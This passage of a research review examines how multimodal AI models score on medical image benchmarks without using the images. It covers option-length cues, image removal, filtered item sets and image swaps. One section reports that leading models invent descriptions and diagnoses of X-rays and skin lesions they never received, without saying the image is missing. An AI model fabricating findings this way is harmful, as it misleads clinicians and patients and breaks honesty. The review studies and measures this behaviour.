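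Length explains part of the difference between the sets. In MedThinkVQA, always choosing the longest option would score at least 38.5%, nearly twice the chance level. In MedXpertQA-MM, the key is the single longest option in only 14.8% of items, so the same strategy has no obvious advantage. But the guesser must have used more than length, such as which diagnoses tend to be keys, because it scored far more than 38.5% on MedThinkVQA and beat chance by almost 16 points on AMBOSS, where the key is rarely the longest option. The guesser had also trained on more records from MedThinkVQA than from any other set, which may have contributed to its high score there.

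### Removing one cue at a time

Above-chance accuracy from the options alone shows that the options contain usable information, but not whether models use it when they also have the image and the stem. Matched repair tests this more directly. The evaluator edits only the suspected cue, leaves the medical content and the correct answer unchanged, and gives the models both versions of the question.

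Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite one or two distractors so that at least one became longer than the key. On the rash item, "Tinea corporis" might become "Tinea corporis, a superficial fungal infection of the skin, also known as ringworm". The key had to stay the same, and the edit could not add a new diagnosis or turn a wrong option into a right one. GPT-5.4 also replaced absolute wording in the distractors, such as "only" or "always", with more specific wrong claims. It edited spatial wording so that the key stood out less by its location, direction or similar detail.

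Experts checked 150 of the edits. They judged 142 medically valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. Seventeen model configurations then answered the original and edited versions 20 times each, with the image and the full text:

| Cue removed | Item pairs | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) | Choice of the edited distractor, points | Choice of the other distractors, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
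| Key is longest | 306 | −6.58 (−7.60 to −5.59) | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Spatial wording | 101 | −4.77 (−5.86 to −3.70) | +2.63 | −0.69 |
| Absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 (−5.18 to −1.79) | +4.07 | −1.46 |

The last two columns show how the models' choice of distractors changed. After the edits, the models chose the edited distractor more often and the others slightly less often. If the edits had only made the items more confusing, the new errors should have been spread over all the distractors. For spatial wording, these columns cover only the 46 pairs in which the edit changed nothing except distractors.

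A longer distractor may also attract more answers because the added detail makes it sound more plausible. To address this, Wang and colleagues shortened only the key and showed the models just the options. The models chose the key 6.79 points less often. In the 71 items where the key was no longer the longest option, they chose the longest distractor 4.82 points more often, although its wording had not changed. In 21 control pairs whose two versions had identical text, the models chose the key only 0.27 points less often, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the larger effects.

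This is good evidence that length itself affects many models' choices. But the shortened key may also have lost useful detail, and the models saw neither stem nor image in that test. The evidence is weaker for the other two cues. Replacing "It always itches" with a specific wrong claim removes an absolute word, but it may also create a better distractor, which lowers scores by itself, as the previous section showed. In the spatial set, 65 of the 101 items were selected for the wording of their prepositions, and only 12 for a real anatomical relation.

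Individual models also differed widely from these averages. Removing the length cue lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score by 10.7 points and MedGemma-27B's by 9.3. GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model in the audit, lost only 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 0.8. Its losses on spatial and absolute wording were 0.5 and 1.4 points, and both intervals also include zero. GPT-5.4 had written the edits, which may have made the new distractors easier for it to reject.

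Still, shortening the key made GPT-5.4 choose it 3.7 points less often (interval 1.5 to 5.9) when the model had only the options. The model probably relies on length when it has no better clue.

The losses were measured on items chosen because they had the cue, so they can't be subtracted directly from a model's overall score. The correct answer is the single longest option in 21.6% of the audited items. If accuracy on those items fell by the same average of 6.58 points, removing the cue everywhere would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points.

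### Changing the order of the options

The position of an answer can also be a cue. If a test writer puts the correct answer under C too often, an examinee who always guesses C will score above chance. Gu and colleagues tested for position effects by shuffling the options of their 175 NEJM items without changing the wording.

| Model | Without image: original order | Without image: shuffled | With image: original order | With image: shuffled |
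|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 32.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 33.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| o3 | 37.7% | 31.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.7% | 33.7% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 0.6% | 46.3% | 46.9% |

Gu and colleagues interpret the lower scores without images as a sign that models rely on the position or format of the options. They say every model's score fell, but o4-mini's did not change, and GPT-4o's scores mostly reflect its refusals. They acknowledge that the small increases with images may be random.

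The decreases may also be random. With 175 items, each of GPT-5's image-free scores has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. If the two scores came from independent samples, their difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a fall of 5.7 points would be unremarkable. The increase of 4.6 points with images is nearly as large, so there is little reason to treat only the fall as a real effect.

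The two scores come from the same items, however, so a paired comparison would be more precise. GPT-5 fell from 66 correct letters to 56. If ten items changed from right to wrong and none the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 times. If 20 items changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, it would occur by chance about one time in ten. Many answers probably changed in both directions, since a model without the image is mostly guessing. The drops for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 add some support, but all the models answered the same 175 items, so these results are not independent.

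Even if the fall is real, a preference for one letter can't explain it, because the correct answers were already spread evenly across the letters before the shuffle. A model could lose accuracy if it had memorised the published items in their original order, or if it combines position with other cues. GPT-5 still scored 32.0% after the shuffle, well above chance, so most of its advantage did not depend on the order. Repeating the test with many different orders would separate a position effect from chance variation in a single shuffle.

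### Does success from the options alone mean the score is inflated?

Models choose the key more often than chance when they see only the options. This finding is well supported, and critics of multiple-choice benchmarks often argue from it that scores are inflated. In an early demonstration with text questions, *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher without the question than they would have by always choosing the most common letter.

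The argument then assumes that the models succeed through superficial cues, which is sometimes true. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about how to demonstrate a chemical reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, not the question, and correctly chose the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

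But a model can also use the options to work out what the question probably was and then answer it, which takes knowledge. In the 2025 study, twelve models answered school science and college questions from the options alone, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the science questions right. The researchers compared the real questions with the ones several models guessed in their written reasoning. On the science questions, the guess matched in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was correct and 9% when it was wrong. On the college questions, the figures were 77% and 13%. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, though the reasoning in this study passed several consistency checks. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

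*BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and fail to infer the real question. Options-only accuracy by itself would overstate the number of items with superficial cues.

This defence works less well for questions about images. On a text item, someone who works out the question usually has all they need to answer it. On the rash item, the list of ring-shaped rashes makes "What is the diagnosis?" easy to guess, but the answer depends on the photograph. Without the photograph, the examinee can only consider which diagnosis item writers tend to choose as the key. That may take some medical knowledge, and inferring the question may show that a model is capable, but a mark earned this way is not evidence that the model recognised the rash.

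The argument also requires that models use the same information when they have the whole item. A student who recognizes erythema migrans by sight, for example, doesn't need to count the words in each option. Wang and colleagues warn that the presence of a cue doesn't show that a model depends on it. Their matched repairs provide evidence that many of the smaller models do depend on cues, but the evidence is not clear for GPT-5.4.

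Finally, the score is inflated only if the model would otherwise have got the item wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% from the options alone and 73.3% with the whole item. Corrected for guessing, the first figure suggests that the options give away the answer on about 13% of items:

(0.321 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221) ≈ 0.13

If GPT-5.4 would have answered all of these items correctly anyway, the options add nothing to its full score. If it would otherwise have guessed on all of them, the options add about 10 points. If these items are as hard for it as the rest, it would have got about 69% of them right without the help, and the options add about 4 points. The last two estimates assume that GPT-5.4 uses the options as much with the image as without it, but the length repairs suggest that it uses them less when it has the image.

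## Answering without the image

A model can answer far more questions correctly from the full text than from the options alone. In Wang and colleagues' audit of six image sets, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% with only the options, 61.6% with the stem added, and 73.3% with the whole item, including the image. It therefore earned 84% of its full score without the image.

### How far an item depends on its image

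Image dependence is the extent to which an examinee needs the image to find the key. The rash item depends heavily on the image with the short stem, but only a little with the long stem, which includes the hiker's story.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use a measure from information theory that makes this exact. If A is the answer, Q the text and V the image, the image contributes

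I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is the average remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. Suppose the hiker's story leaves an examinee 90% sure of erythema migrans, with the other 10% spread evenly over the four distractors. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.67 bits. With the short stem and five equally likely options, it is 2.32 bits. If the photograph settles the diagnosis, the same photograph supplies 0.67 bits in the first case and 2.32 bits in the second.

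Evaluators usually can't measure these probabilities, so they give a model the same items with and without the images and compare the scores. The difference depends on the model as well as the items, because a model has to know about Lyme disease to benefit from "Connecticut" and has to be able to tell rashes apart to benefit from the photograph.

### Where the right answers come from

Text-only success has at least four sources, and whether each is a fault depends on what the score is meant to show.

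| Source | On the rash item | Fault in a test of image reading? | Fault in a test of diagnosis from history and image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound inference from the history | Ticks, June and a two-week delay suggest Lyme disease | Yes | No |
| Disease frequencies | Item writers often ask about Lyme disease | Yes | Only if the frequencies differ from those among patients |
| Memory of a public item | The model saw this item and its answer in training | Yes | Yes |
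| Cues | The key is the longest option | Yes | Yes |

None of them is a fault if the claim is only that the model picks the key on this set of items.

Doctors also use frequencies, since a common disease is a better first guess than a rare one, but the frequencies of answers in a quiz can differ from those of diseases in patients. *ModaLens* (2026), a study of models that read chest X-rays together with the radiologist's report, includes a test with one yes/no question for each of 3,199 cases. The right answer was "yes" in 2,707 of them. With neither image nor report, the model scored 84.6%, the same as the share of "yes" answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, was 50%, the same as for a model that always answers "yes". Giving it the X-ray without the report lowered its accuracy to 77.3%.

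Memory is harder to isolate. The NEJM Image Challenge and its answers are online, and Gu and colleagues warn that models may have learned such items in training. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. The name may have helped the model recall particular items, or it may only have indicated what style of question to expect. Testing models on new items that have never been online would separate memory from the other three sources, provided the new items resemble the old ones in difficulty and style.

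### Removing the images from two journal quizzes

Gu and colleagues tested models on 743 items from the NEJM Image Challenge and 1,141 from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, after leaving out items that triggered content filters. They ran each item twice, once with its image and once with the text alone.

| Model | NEJM: with image | NEJM: text only | JAMA: with image | JAMA: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
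| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by 13.3 points on NEJM and 3.7 on JAMA. GPT-4o's score fell much more on NEJM, perhaps partly because it tends to refuse to answer when an image is missing. Its score fell by only one point on JAMA, so either it seldom refused there or its refusals had little effect on its score.

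The effect of removing the image varied considerably across the NEJM items. On the 175 items that clinicians had agreed require the image, GPT-5's score fell from 66.3% to 37.7%, a loss of 50 marks. If all 175 are among the 743 items in the whole set, they account for about half of the 99 marks GPT-5 lost, although they make up less than a quarter of the set. On the other 568 items, it would have scored about 85% with the image and 77% without. An overall NEJM score is therefore a poor measure of image reading unless the items that need the image are counted separately.

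The same team had three board-certified clinicians rate whole item sets on ten scales, including whether someone could answer correctly without the image (yes, maybe or no). The clinicians judged that JAMA needs substantial reasoning but is mostly solvable from text. They rated NEJM high on both reasoning and visual demands, and judged that VQA-RAD, the set of short radiology questions, depends on the image but requires little reasoning. They agreed most on whether the image was needed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

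The ratings fit the results of removing the images for JAMA. They are less helpful for NEJM, because one median rating per set can't show that some items need the image and others don't. The high kappa was also calculated from fewer than ten item sets. Clinicians who judge that nobody could answer from the text have in mind someone using medical knowledge, but a model may also use memory or cues.

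### What the stem and the image each add

Wang and colleagues tested four combinations of inputs on all 7,706 items in their audit, so the stem and the image can be added in either order.

| Input | Mean of 13 open-model configurations | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Stem and options (text-only) | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Everything | 62.6% | 73.3% |

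For the open models, the stem added 24 points to the score from the options alone, and the image added 14. Together they added 33 points, less than the sum of 38, because the stem and the image often supply the same information. For example, a photograph of an expanding ring and a story about a tick both lead to B. The image therefore added 14 points without the stem but only 9 with it. For GPT-5.4, it added 20 points without the stem and 12 with it.

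Random guessing would have scored about 22% on these items. The open models scored 32 points above that with the text alone and 41 points above it with both text and image, so they achieved 79% of their gain over chance without the image.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with 9 billion parameters to answer from the stem and options. It scored 53.8% on 3,743 items it had not trained on, but its scores varied by set: 87.8% on AMBOSS, the question bank for medical learners, 70.2% on JAMA, 56.1% on NEJM and 34.4% on MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without the images in the experiments by Asadi and colleagues, so the smaller model's low score there was partly due to a lack of medical knowledge and does not show that the set depends heavily on its images.

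### Licensing examinations and newer models

Xun and colleagues removed the images from 2,579 questions in the Japanese licensing examinations. The average score of six proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell only 5.7 points on the physician examination, from 87.5% to 81.8%. It fell 31.6 points on the pharmacist examination and 39.8 points on the public health nurse examination, although the last figure comes from just 36 questions.

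The kind of image explains much of this. The averages below are for the same six models:

| Image type | Questions | With image | Without image | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 43 | 80.2% | 79.5% | 0.8 |
| Clinical photograph | 693 | 62.7% | 55.1% | 7.6 |
| Radiology | 482 | 77.3% | 68.1% | 9.2 |
| Waveform (such as an ECG) | 99 | 74.6% | 62.3% | 12.3 |
| Pathology or microscopy | 122 | 80.1% | 64.9% | 15.2 |
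| Diagram | 333 | 62.1% | 42.1% | 20.0 |
| Chart or table | 678 | 69.5% | 45.1% | 24.4 |
| Chemical structure | 126 | 75.1% | 37.0% | 38.1 |

Removing charts and chemical structures lowered the models' scores far more than removing photographs and X-rays. A question about an X-ray usually includes the patient's age, symptoms and history in its stem, whereas a question about a table of infection rates rarely repeats the rates. This weakens the case for using such examinations as evidence that models read clinical images.

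Xun and colleagues conclude that for photographs and radiology the stem typically gives enough context to answer the question. That is reasonable for radiology, but less so for photographs, where the models got 45% of the questions wrong without the image and 37% wrong with it. If the photographs contain the missing information, the models often failed to use it. A small drop in score without the image can mean that the text was sufficient or that the model couldn't read the image. The second explanation is more likely for the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, which scored 36.3% with the images and 34.8% without them.

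Refusals complicate this comparison too. Without the images, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, often explaining that a figure was missing. Counting refusals as wrong gives GPT-5 mini a loss of 23.1 points. Leaving those questions out reduces the loss to 12.2 points, but it excludes the questions that the model had identified as needing the image. Xun and colleagues therefore asked both models to guess on the questions they had refused. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, little better than the chance level of about 20%. Crediting GPT-5 mini's refusals at 24.5% gives a loss of 18.1 points, which is probably the fairest of the three estimates. The low scores also suggest that the models tended to refuse questions they could not answer without the image.

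Other tests from 2026 also found that models can answer many questions from the text alone. *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images in a medical benchmark with blank ones. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.0% to 54.9%, GPT-5 mini from 67.7% to 50.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 57.3% to 43.3%. All three models kept about three quarters of their accuracy, although the test was meant to confirm that text alone cannot solve the benchmark.

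Two models with nearly the same score with images can also differ widely without them. *PathoJev* (2026) presents two sizes of a pathology model. On a question set called PathVQA, the smaller one scored 94.6% and the larger one 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. The larger model may have learned more pathology or more of the set's regularities, and these scores can't show which.

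### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford reported in March 2026 that leading models often describe a missing image instead of stating that they are answering from the text alone. The team wrote 200 open-ended questions about images in medicine, science, art and other fields, and sent them to the models without attaching the images or warning that they were missing. Another model, GPT-5, then checked each reply for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The team uses the term "mirage" for a reply that contains neither.

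GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described clinical images they had not been given. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report in the usual format and reported no acute abnormality. When asked about a skin lesion, Claude described a raised, scaly plaque more than a centimetre across. Given the same question about a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and Claude identified it as heart muscle. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore produce an ordinary-looking report on an X-ray the model never received.

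Instructing models to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, made mirages more frequent in nearly all of them. The models noticed the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interface that researchers use, but this difference disappeared when the prompt said there was one attachment. Asadi and colleagues included such a line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose absent scans and photographs, 200 times for each of five image types. The invented findings tended towards serious disease. Because this prompt was misleading, the model may invent findings less often when an image simply fails to arrive.

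Replies from later models still seldom mention that an image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions with no clinical focus, tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Without the images, only 9.2% of the replies stated that necessary visual evidence was missing, and mean accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0%. The models were prompted for an answer, so a model may have detected that the evidence was missing and answered anyway.

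Ahmed and colleagues trace the habit to training. A model learns by predicting the answers to questions about images. If the text nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it, and the gap in their average training loss equals I(A; V | Q), defined above. Training data also rarely include questions with missing images, so the model has little chance to learn to decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that when the image is missing, the model answers as if the most likely image were present. Since people tend to publish images that show something noteworthy, this could explain why the answers lean towards serious disease.

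Ahmed and colleagues tested a remedy by training models on questions with the right image, a blank image or a wrong one, and training them to decline in the last two cases. Across 15 runs, the share of blank or wrong images that the models treated as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, the models also declined some questions whose image was valid, up to 25% of them in one run. When the researchers instead trained a model only to favour the right image over wrong ones, as their theory proposes, it still answered without valid images about as often as before. This supports the second half of their explanation, that models answer because they have not been trained to decline, more than the first.

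### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues summarise their benchmark tests as the ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The ratio overstates how much the text contributes, because both scores include correct guesses. A model that guessed at random with and without the image would get a ratio of 1.

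Their counts for the 2,000 five-option items in MedXpertQA-MM can be used to correct for guessing. GPT-5.1 answered 877 items (43.9%) correctly without images and scored 65.5% with them. The published method divides the first score by the second, which gives 0.439/0.655, or 0.67. Subtracting the 20% expected from blind guessing from both scores gives 0.239/0.455, or 0.52.

| Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
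|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The same counts contradict one of the paper's broader claims. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images exceeded the additional accuracy gained from images. But on MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 items correctly without images, or 37.9%, and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. These counts come from a later experiment in the paper, so the claim may hold for an earlier run. Even so, it compares a score that includes lucky guesses with a gain that mostly doesn't. After subtracting chance, Gemini 3 Pro's gain from images on MedXpertQA-MM is more than twice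 its accuracy from the text alone.

Neither version of the ratio measures how often a model ignored the image when it answered correctly. In the Japanese examinations, GPT-5 answered 53.2% of the image questions correctly both with and without the image, 26.6% only with it and 3.7% only without it. On the 53.2%, it may still have used the image when it had one.

### The text-only model that beat the radiologists

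ReXVQA is a large set of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the set's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model scored higher than the leading vision-language models and the human readers.

The way Pal and colleagues built the set helps explain this, since GPT-4o wrote every item from the same prompts. About 36% of the questions ask which findings are present, and another 36% ask which are absent. A model that generates hundreds of thousands of such questions will repeat certain patterns. For example, it may often use the same few findings as the correct answer to questions about absence, or describe true findings more precisely than invented ones. A model trained on 100,000 examples can learn these patterns without learning what a lung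 looks like.

The small model probably did not memorize the test items, because the developers released its base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared and part of the test set is private. It probably relied on answer frequencies and cues in the questions. The residents who provided the human scores had no comparable chance to learn the question writer's habits, so the comparison does not show that the small model knows more radiology than they do.

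As with the trained options-only guesser, the result shows how much the text reveals about the answers, but not that MedGemma or any other model got its ReXVQA score by relying on the text. The concern is greatest for models trained on ReXVQA's public questions, since they could learn to rely on the same clues in the text even when they are given the X-rays.

A text-only model without that preparation may do much worse. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on a mixed set of chest X-ray questions. On the questions that need the image, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer to yes/no questions. On questions about whether a finding is present, it scored 57.5%, while a model that sees only the X-ray scored 72.2%. These questions differ from those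 in ReXVQA, so the contrast with the ReXVQA results is suggestive at best.

### Telling the model to guess

In most of their tests, Asadi and colleagues left out the image without mentioning it, and the prompt still asked for an answer based on it. In another test, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and give its reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2, which is too one-sided to be chance if the subjects are roughly independent.

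Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two modes. It reasons cautiously from what the text states when it answers as a guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were present.

The new prompt could explain this more simply in two ways. Its added instruction asked for a written reason, and Gu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' accuracy on about 100 items from NEJM and VQA-RAD. The prompt also contradicted itself, because it still referred to the provided image before stating that there was none.

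The word "guess" may also change which answer seems best. With the short stem, a model that knows it can't see the rash might sensibly choose ringworm because it is common. A model that assumes it is taking a normal quiz might expect a picture worth publishing and choose erythema migrans. The second assumption is more likely to lead to the keyed answer, and a model doesn't need a hidden mode to make it. Telling the model that the image is missing, without asking for a guess or a reason, would help separate these explanations.

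In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that some image-free answers come directly from patterns in the text, while others involve a false internal image that the model then treats as real. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models that had received the images, to recognise replies that stayed nearly the same when the image was removed. On VQA-RAD, whose short questions give little context, the classifiers were right 72–75% of the time in matched comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. On MedXpertQA, which has long case histories, they were right 57–68% of the time.

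Ben-Levi and colleagues take the difference as a sign that false images are more common on VQA-RAD. But a model that reads an X-ray correctly, and could also have guessed the answer, gives the same reply with and without the image, so it gets the same label as a model that imagined the X-ray. The classifiers may be detecting easy questions or familiar phrasing. The researchers call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and leave the causal test to future work.

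Whatever the cause, an evaluator who uses text-only accuracy to find items that don't need their image will find fewer of them by telling the model to guess than by leaving out the image without comment.

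## Filtered questions and swapped images as tests of image use

An evaluator can discard the items a model can answer without the image and score the model on the rest. The evaluator can also swap an item's image and check whether the model's answer changes. Both methods keep the options and the answer letter, so marking stays as simple as before.

### Removing items that models answer without the image

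Asadi and colleagues call their filter B-Clean. It works as follows:

1. Every model in the comparison answers all the items without images, and the prompt doesn't mention that they are missing.
2. The evaluator removes each item that at least one model answered correctly.
3. The models answer the remaining items with the images.

In an optional extra step, the evaluator trains a text-only model on the removed items and any public training questions, then removes whatever that model gets right. The team skipped this step when they compared three models on three item sets:

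| Item set | Items before | Items after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removed 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of its items can do without their images. A blind guesser misses a five-option item 80% of the time, so the share that three independent guessers would remove is

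1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

Guessers remove 976 of the 2,000 items without using any information from the text. Ten guessers would remove 89%, so the share removed depends heavily on the number of models.

Ahmed and colleagues made the same comparison for five models. At least one model answered correctly without the image on 61.0% of 2,280 multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% expected if all five had guessed independently. Models can fall below the guessing figure because they refuse some questions and often agree on the same wrong option. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that little can be learned from such counts. On open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, at least one model answered correctly without the image 17.5% of the time.

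### Why accuracy falls on the remaining items

Lucky guesses increase the number of items removed, but they don't by themselves explain why accuracy falls. They are as likely on hard items as on easy ones, so removing the items guessed correctly is like removing items at random, and a model should on average score about the same on a random half of a test as on the whole test.

The one exception is that a model unable to read an image may make the same guess with or without it, and the filter then removes the points it got by luck. But this effect is limited, because correcting GPT-5.1's 65.5% for blind guessing gives about 57%, still far above the 41.1% it scored after filtering.

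The published counts imply that GPT-5.1, with the images, scored about 74% on the items that the filter removed. Some were probably easier because the text helped, but they may also have been easier for other reasons, such as asking about a well-known disease with a typical appearance. An examinee who has never heard of erythema migrans will fail the rash item whether or not the photograph accompanies the hiker's story. The filter keeps such an item, although it is difficult because of the medical knowledge it requires rather than because the image is hard to read.

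The filter also keeps items with wrong answer keys. If the rash item's key were mistakenly ringworm, good models would choose erythema migrans with or without the photograph and be marked wrong both times. Suppose 3% of the 2,000 items had wrong keys that no model chose. The filter would keep all 60, which would make up 12% of the remaining 514 items.

The filtered score can still provide evidence of image use. GPT-5.1 had missed every surviving item without the image. If adding the image had only made the model switch to another option at random, it would have been right about 25% of the time. It scored 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM, well above that rate, so the images probably gave it useful information. On MicroVQA, none of the three models reached 25%, so their filtered scores don't provide this evidence. Models' answers also vary from run to run, and a second image-free run on the surviving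 items would show how many they get right through that variation alone.

The models' ranking changed on two of the three sets, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that the original rankings partly reflected answers from the text. The changes are too small to support this conclusion. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten items on MedXpertQA-MM, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five on MMMU-Pro.

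The filter can also favour models that refuse to answer without an image. Such a model causes few questions to be removed, so questions it could answer from the text alone may stay in the set and raise its score once an image is attached. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the filtered scores with those of models that were not used in the filtering.

Repeating the image-free test reduces the effect of luck. *CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark for image captions, has a text-only model answer each question ten times with the options shuffled, and discards the question only if the model's accuracy exceeds a threshold slightly above chance. The threshold matters because random guessing on a five-option question gets at least three of ten tries right 32% of the time, but at least five right only 3% of the time. For *VeriSciQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific figures, reviewers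 examined 50 questions that a text-only filter had rejected. They judged that 17 needed the figure, and that the filter had rejected some of these because of lucky guesses.

### The 1,000-item MedQA-MM subset

Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate filter to build a set of 1,000 items, called MedQA-MM like their audit. They started with the 4,432 items in MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the health part of MMMU. They scored items for difficulty and dependence on the image, repaired or removed those with suspected cues, and excluded items in which a visible implant or other treatment device gave away the answer.

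On the resulting set, accuracy was 5.2% with the stem and options, 12.3% with the options alone, 28.5% with the image and options, and 26.6% with the stem, image and options.

Blind guessing would score about 20%, so the 5.2% score reflects how the questions were selected. To score that far below chance, a model has to refuse often or choose wrong options systematically. Selection can produce systematic errors if it favours questions that similar models have already missed. For example, a model given the short stem without the photograph might choose ringworm every time. Because ringworm is wrong, the question appears to require its image, and the model makes the same mistake when the evaluator tests it again. A new model that tends to choose different answers would probably score closer to 20%.

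The rise from 5.2% to 26.6% when the image is added is weak evidence that the model uses the image, because a model that dropped each of its text-only answers and picked another option at random would score about 24%.

Selection may also explain why the models did slightly better without the stem, if it favoured items whose text misleads them. In the full audit, adding the stem to the image and options raised the open models' score by 19 points, but in the subset it lowered the score by 2. To look for misleading stems, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 wrong answers from each of three models. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the stem had overridden decisive evidence in the image in 32 of the 300. Medical experts reviewed 100 of the 300 and agreed with it in 92.

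The same experts assigned a main cause to each of 70 other errors from a development sample:

| Main cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Fault in the item or its data | 29 |
| Reasoning, or combining the evidence | 21 |
| Understanding the image | 15 |
| Response or scoring | 3 |
| Shortcut or fixation on one clue | 2 |

Only 15 of the 70 errors were mainly failures to understand the image, although the set is meant to depend on images. The 29 errors traced to faulty items or data are a larger problem, because a model may have read the image correctly and still been marked wrong. Wang and colleagues do not extend these shares to the whole set. If the shares held there, about 30 of every 100 answers would be wrong because of the item, and even an excellent reader of medical images would score only about 70%.

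### Replacing the image with one that matches a distractor

Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM items whose correct answer depends closely on visual features. They replaced each image with one that matches a distractor and left the question and options unchanged. On the rash item, a photograph of ringworm would replace the one of erythema migrans, and C would become the correct answer. The team searched Google Images for replacements of the same image type and body part, and checked by hand that each matched its disease label.

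| Model | Original image | New image | Most a model ignoring images could score on the new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 19.2% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 63.3% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the drops in score to models relying on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the image. But GPT-5's 51.7% is well above the chance level of 20%, and comparing it with chance understates the evidence for image use. A model that ignores images gives the same answer to both versions of a question, and that answer can't be correct both times. Since GPT-5 was right on 83.3% of the originals, it could have scored at most 16.7% on the new versions if it had ignored the images. Its actual scores mean it got both versions right on at least 35% of the questions.

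The last column of the table compares each model's result with this limit. Three models clearly exceed it. o4-mini exceeds it by only 9 points, which could be chance with 40 items. GPT-4o stays below it, so its scores don't show whether it uses the images.

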